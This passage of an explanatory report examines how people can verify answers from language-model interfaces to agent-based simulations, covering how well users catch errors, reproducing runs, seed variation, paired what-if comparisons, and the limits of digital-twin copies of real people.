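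The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but this hides a large difference in the errors they caught. Accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Acceptance counts right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers, so the share of wrong answers caught is approximately:

0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.30)

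The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Help | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% |

People with the AI explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. The test was harsh because the prompt instructed the second model to justify each answer, whether it was right or wrong. A model instructed to look for faults might help people more. Still, showing the relevant entries from the record seems safer than showing another model's assessment of the reply. For lists and summaries, the full article gave the highest accuracy, so a short extract may not be enough to check a summary of a simulation.

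### Whether users check at all

Unlike the people in these experiments, who were told to look for errors, ordinary users rarely open sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries. Even asking users to judge accuracy may not help much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to do this while using nine chat systems. On ChatGPT, the system with the most activity, the students pointed at about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

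People report more checking than these click counts show. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verify a language model's output, and 11% said they never do. The groups and tasks differ, and the click counts miss people who check by searching elsewhere. Users of a simulation cannot search elsewhere, because the facts about an invented pupil exist only in the simulation's data.

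*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on simulated people. In the study, 54 users questioned AI-generated personas, which are invented customers that a language model builds from survey data. One question had no answer in the data. The personas gave a plausible but incorrect answer to it 52% of the time, and users accepted 57% of those answers. Users therefore believed a made-up answer about 30% of the time that question was asked.

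Showing the generated query helps only people who can read it, and it doesn't always help them. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 12 tasks to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote their own queries, and ten used an interface in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could inspect and edit. The people using the interface were 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and in one session the system timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks.

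Over half of the wrong answers from the GPT-4o group came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The query was on screen the whole time, but for users who can't read SQL, the interface could also describe the query's conditions in words, such as "counts every author whose name contains 'Adam' anywhere".

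A participant in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) said they trusted answers more because they came from queries on stored data. That trust would be misplaced for a query like the one that counted the Adamses.

Labels and warnings on AI answers have uneven effects. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who used AI-written materials labeled "expert-verified" and found that the label took the place of systematic checking. Such a label can still reassure people after the checking behind it has become careless. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks with 192 people answering medical questions. Marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, and marking individual reasoning steps made them less likely to search the web or open links. In *PaperTrail* (2026), links between claims and evidence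 lowered people's trust in the language model without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such studies, found that general warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. When a user asks why a pupil stayed at home, an interface to a simulation could therefore show "This pupil's record contains no reasons for absence" instead of "AI can make mistakes".

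A verification mark can be specific in the same way. From "Number matches the enrolment table, day 120", a user can see that a program has checked only the number. A developer can test this wording by planting known errors in replies to test users, as in both experiments on human checkers, and counting how many errors the users catch with and without the wording.

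## What a checked answer says about the simulation and the real world

Suppose an interface reports that 12% of the pupils in a simulated town dropped out of school, and labels the number "Matches the dropout table, run 12". The label is accurate, but it shows only that the number matches the table. Another run of the same simulation might give 9% or 15%, and the rate in a real town might be different again.

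### Four links from a sentence to the world

Four links connect the reply to a real town, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What could be wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to record | The reply misstates the stored data | The entries or query behind the number |
| Record to run | The table belongs to another run, or someone has edited it | A repeat of the run that produces the same table |
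| Run to model | The result is a fluke of one random seed, or the program differs from the model's description | Runs with other seeds, and a check of the program against its description |
| Model to world | The model's assumptions don't hold in the real town | Real data that the modeller did not use to build the model |

Methods for grounding answers mostly strengthen the link from sentence to record. Strong evidence for one link doesn't support the others, as the Twinner's school-dropout demonstration shows. The demonstration makes every rural pupil drop out, so if a user asks what share of them did, the correct reply is "all of them". That reply would match the record, and repeating the run with the same seed or any other would give the same result, but it is not evidence about real pupils in Kragerø.

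### Repeating a run

To repeat a run from the beginning, a program needs three things:

- the complete inputs, including the starting population and every setting left at its default
- the exact version of the model's code and of the software packages it uses
- the random seed

Researchers often fail to keep or publish all of this. Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, tried to regenerate the published results of eight healthcare simulations from the original code. Most followed patients or staff through events such as arrival and treatment, so they weren't necessarily agent-based, but repeating them takes the same information. Heather and colleagues fully reproduced four of the studies. They worked for 18 to 28 hours on each of the other four and reproduced between 12.5% and 94.1% of the results they set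 out to check.

In four of the eight studies, the settings in the code did not match those in the article. One team had updated its code after publication, so it was unclear which version had produced the results. Three studies had no seed, so when the numbers differed, Heather and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was chance or a fault in the code. None of the eight listed the versions of all its software packages.

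To start a run from the middle, the program has to restore both the state of the simulation at that point and the program's place in the sequence of random numbers. For example, a user might pause the invented town on day 120 and ask what would happen from there if the school bus stopped running. The original seed is not enough, because it restarts the sequence from the beginning.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) measured this effect with 24 saved states from tests of AI agents. Two fresh runs with the same seed always agreed. But when an exact copy of a saved state was restored without its place in the random sequence, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases under one setting and 20 under another. Saving that place as well removed every difference. Five copies restored without it all agreed with one another, so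 comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

A language model that operates the simulation adds its own variation. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), seven language models each tried three times to adjust a simulation's settings until its results matched a set of targets. No two of the 21 sessions ran alike, although the final settings agreed. To guarantee that a run can be repeated, an interface therefore has to log the inputs the language model set as well as the user's question.

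### One run and twenty runs

Repeating a run with the same seed can confirm that the record is genuine, but only runs with other seeds can show whether the result is typical. Suppose a developer runs the invented town 20 times, changing only the seed. The dropout rate averages 12.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval for the model's average is then:

12.0 ± 2.093 × 2.0 / √20 = 12.0 ± 0.94

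The 2.093 comes from Student's t distribution, the usual choice for a sample this small. The interval runs from about 11.1% to 12.9%.

Individual runs vary more than this. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one further run is 12.0 ± 2.093 × 2.0 × √(1 + 1/20), or about 7.7% to 16.3%. A planner may care more about this wider range, because a real town has only one outcome each year.

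Both ranges measure variation between runs, not error in the model. With 2,000 runs and the same standard deviation, the interval for the average would shrink to between 11.9% and 12.1%. If the real rate were 18% because the modeller had left out an important cause of dropout, the extra runs would narrow the interval without bringing the average closer to 18%.

An interface that reports one run at a time also makes it easy for users to pick the result they want. In this example, about 16% of runs would give a dropout rate below 10%, so a user who tried five seeds would have a 58% chance of getting at least one. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting the distribution of results instead of selected runs.

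Twenty runs can also share a programming mistake. If the model's description defines a dropout as a pupil who has been absent for 10 days but the code uses 15, every run will apply the wrong rule. Reading the code may reveal the mistake. A more demanding test is for someone else to rebuild the model from its description.

A realistic aim for a rebuilt model is a similar distribution of results to the original's, or at least the same relationships, such as more dropouts among pupils with longer journeys. It should not have to give identical numbers, which *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes as generally feasible only when both versions share roughly the same code, random-number generator and seeds. That paper cites a project that tried to rebuild 18 models with the help of the ODD protocol, the standard format for describing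 them, and succeeded at least partly with 15. *VISA* (2026), which proposes a more structured format, lists incomplete descriptions of agents' behaviour and ambiguous interaction rules among the main reasons such attempts fail.

### What-if questions as requests for a new run

Answering what-if questions, such as how many pupils Grade 1 would have if a second school opened, requires a new simulation run. Giabbanelli and colleagues, who wrote the zoning example, propose handling these questions in three phases.

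1. The language model identifies what the user wants to change, which outcome matters and for whom, then looks for a simulation with equivalent inputs and outputs. Inputs that the user didn't mention can keep their usual values.
2. If the match is too poor, the interface rewords the question or asks the user to clarify it. Rewording can change the meaning. When someone asked GPT-3.5 how to have a good career in "modeling", for example, it assumed they meant fashion.
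3. The interface turns phrases such as "modest increase" into numbers and runs the simulation, several times if chance is involved. The language model then explains the results.

This design has not been tested, and Giabbanelli and colleagues point out a danger in answering questions one at a time. They cite work on suicide prevention in which users of a model could ask about training more doctors, then about adding mental health education, and find that each measure alone has little or no effect. Doing both could increase suicidal behaviour by creating more demand for services than the system could meet. A user who planned to do both would get an accurate answer about each measure but no warning about combining them. The interface could reduce this risk by asking whether the user plans to combine measures.

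A language model may also answer a what-if question without running the simulation. Giabbanelli and colleagues note that GPT can describe how some well-known simulations behave because its training data included them. A what-if answer should identify the runs behind it so users can tell a new result from one drawn from training data.

Developers have begun to build such interfaces. *Simulation Agent* (Kleiman, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the consulting firm PwC that uses GPT-4o. The model's "modify inputs" tool changes a value in a chosen field of an input file, and its "run simulation" tool starts the run. Other tools briefly summarize the output files for the model to interpret.

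Changing the right input can be difficult. Kleiman and colleagues give the example of a setting called "choiceFunction", whose values 1, 2 and 3 select different algorithms. They explain the input files and fields in their prompt, but do not report how often the model sets the fields correctly or how accurate its answers are.

In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) report results from drug manufacturing. Their system starts from a baseline, changes only one input, and compares the two outcomes. Language models plan the experiment and interpret the results, while an ordinary program runs the simulation. Two specialists assessed the system on five tasks, with and without a first step that lists the task's requirements.

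| Measure | Full system | Without the requirements step |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Simulation calls that were appropriate | 94% | 65% |
| Necessary simulation calls that the system made | 64% | 69% |
| Hypotheses that the simulation confirmed | 76% | 45% |

Without the simulation, correctness fell below 3. But even the full system made only 64% of the necessary calls, so some of its advice may have been based on too few comparisons. In one example, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. The system compared cooling rates of 3.0 and 5.25 °C per hour, found that the faster rate gave larger crystals, and suggested going beyond 5.25. The effect could level off or reverse at higher rates, and one more run would have tested the suggestion, but the answer cited no run above 5.25.

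### Comparing runs with and without a change

*A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (Sui, Zhang and Lin, 2026) separates the language model further from the calculation. It trains a simulation of power-engineering research on about 1.1 million papers to explore the field's future. A user might ask what would happen if researchers suddenly published many papers on a new method. One language model translates the question into instructions, a program runs the simulation with and without the change, and another language model writes the answer from the program's output alone.

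The translating model chose exactly the right kind of instruction for 87.8% of 449 new questions, compared with 76.8% for a general-purpose model. A separate language model judged 215 answers and found that the output supported 90% of their claims. Two other judges gave higher scores but agreed only weakly with it on individual answers, so 90% is a rough estimate.

Both simulations use the same random numbers, so chance affects them in similar ways and partly cancels out of the comparison. For two results A and B:

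variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

A developer might test a new bus route in the invented town with 20 pairs of runs. If the dropout rate has a standard deviation of 2.0 points both with and without the route, and the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 if the runs used unrelated seeds. The 95% interval for the average difference is about ±0.6 points with pairing and ±1.3 without it. If the route lowered the average dropout rate by 1 point, the reduction would be clear only in the paired runs.

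Sui and colleagues also give every answer a badge, such as "validated", "partial" or "extrapolation", to show how well real evidence supports the estimated effect. Average faithfulness to the simulation's output hardly differed between badges, ranging from 4.10 to 4.17 out of 5. A user therefore couldn't have told extrapolations from validated results by how well the answers matched the output.

### Simulated residents in real homes

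Agents in the same simulation can relate to the real world in different ways. The Twinner's school agents use official pupil numbers, so a correct reply about a school should match the real school on the date of those statistics. But its residents are synthetic. Gürcan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a European survey of living conditions to generate adults, and they can use local statistics to form households with children.

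The program then places these people at random in real homes within the municipality. Gürcan and colleagues write that any similarities to the people who live there are "incidental". If a user clicks on a house and is told that its resident is unemployed and in poor health, the reply may match the record, but it doesn't describe the actual occupant.

Random placement also limits what can be inferred from larger patterns. If many simulated residents of one street are in poor health, the cluster is probably due to chance, because the program didn't use the real residents' health to place them. Totals for the whole municipality are better supported, provided the synthetic population reproduces local statistics. But matching the statistics used to build the model is only weak evidence that its other results are accurate. A better test would compare the simulation with facts the modeller had left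 out, such as recent dropout rates at each school.

Sui and colleagues ran such a test on 186 real bursts of papers that the model had not used in training. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.557. The system ranked effects well but underestimated their size, so they report rankings and directions instead of exact amounts. A school simulation with similar test results could support "the bus route would reduce dropout" better than "it would reduce dropout by 1.0 point".

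The system withholds some estimates, such as the effect of funding. Topics grew after a funder entered them, but a placebo test showed a similar effect, which suggests that funders choose topics that are already growing.

### Copies of real people

Some researchers want each simulated person to match a real one. They give a language model detailed information about someone and have it answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested such copies in 19 studies with 1,784 people. The journal *Science Advances* has since published the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

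Each copy had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including personality tests and economic choices. The people and their copies then answered the same new questions, on topics such as online privacy and hiring by algorithm. Peng and colleagues compared them on 164 outcomes, using two main measures. Correlation shows whether the copies of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Accuracy measures how close each copy came to its own person:

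accuracy = 1 − average distance between the answers / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Random answers also score fairly well on this measure (see the table).

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
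| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Compared with 14 demographic facts, the full set of answers improved the correlation but did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4, and the model predicts 3 for both from demographic facts alone. With more information, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still leaves each prediction off by 1.

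The copies were not much better as a group. Their mean answer was, on average, 0.352 standard deviations from the human mean, roughly the error to expect from asking only ten people. Their answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The copies relied heavily on demographics and were more accurate for people with higher education and income. They also took a more favorable view of people and technology, and made more rational choices, than the people they represented.

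These results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none exceeded the correlation of 0.232 they obtained from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. Newer models may do better. An earlier study built copies of people from two-hour interviews and reported that the copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own. It also found a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared different people on the same question.

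The correlation of 0.20 comes from copies whose behaviour a language model produces, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of agents that follow written rules, such as the Twinner's residents.

That dependence on a language model makes results more sensitive to wording. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested language-model agents in four simulated worlds and found that some conclusions changed with the wording of a rule or the position of a sentence. Old runs can also be harder to repeat. The economist Steve Bickley warns that companies can change or retire their models without notice, after which a stored prompt and seed may not reproduce the result.

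The difference narrows when a user asks one of the Twinner's residents for an opinion. If the record doesn't include the resident's view on a new bus route, the language model has to infer it from the profile, much as it does for a copy. But for the resident, there is no real person whose answer could show whether the inference was right.

### The debate over policy use

Supporters of conversational interfaces want more people to have a say in how simulations inform policy. Gürcan and colleagues argue that plain language lets policymakers and other non-specialists explore social problems without programming, and test ideas without the risks of trying them on real people. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system in which policymakers can step into a simulated emergency, inspect the agents' behaviour and explore alternatives together. A language model chooses the simulated people's destinations,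 and an ordinary program moves them. The researchers have not yet validated the system beyond one setting.

A simulation can be useful for this kind of exploration even if it can't forecast. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) cites the modeller Joshua Epstein's list of sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including discovering new questions and narrowing the range of plausible outcomes. Users of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, varied how strongly residents preferred similar neighbours, compared the results, and learned that even a mild preference could sharply divide a simulated town.

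Chen argues that a conversation discourages such comparisons. When every question gets a fluent reply, users tend to judge one answer at a time and treat the simulation as a crystal ball, and a more accurate model wouldn't solve this. Chen is writing about simulations with language-model agents and reports no experiment, but the concern also applies to rule-driven simulations because it comes from the question-and-answer format.

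Taillandier and colleagues see high value in using language-model agents for educational games and role-play. They accept exploration if the patterns hold across different seeds, wordings and language models, but they consider precise forecasts, such as the exact effect of a policy, unsupported. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes untested behaviour look credible. The Twinner could mislead users in a similar way, because its real map and schools might make an invented dropout rule look like a finding.

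Wider access is easier to defend if the interface compares runs by default. When a user asks about the bus route, it could show this answer: "In 20 paired runs, the route lowered the dropout rate by an average of 1.0 point (95% interval: 0.4 to 1.6). Nobody has tested this model against real dropout rates." A council could reasonably use that answer to decide whether to study or pilot the route, but not to budget for the number of pupils the route would keep in school.
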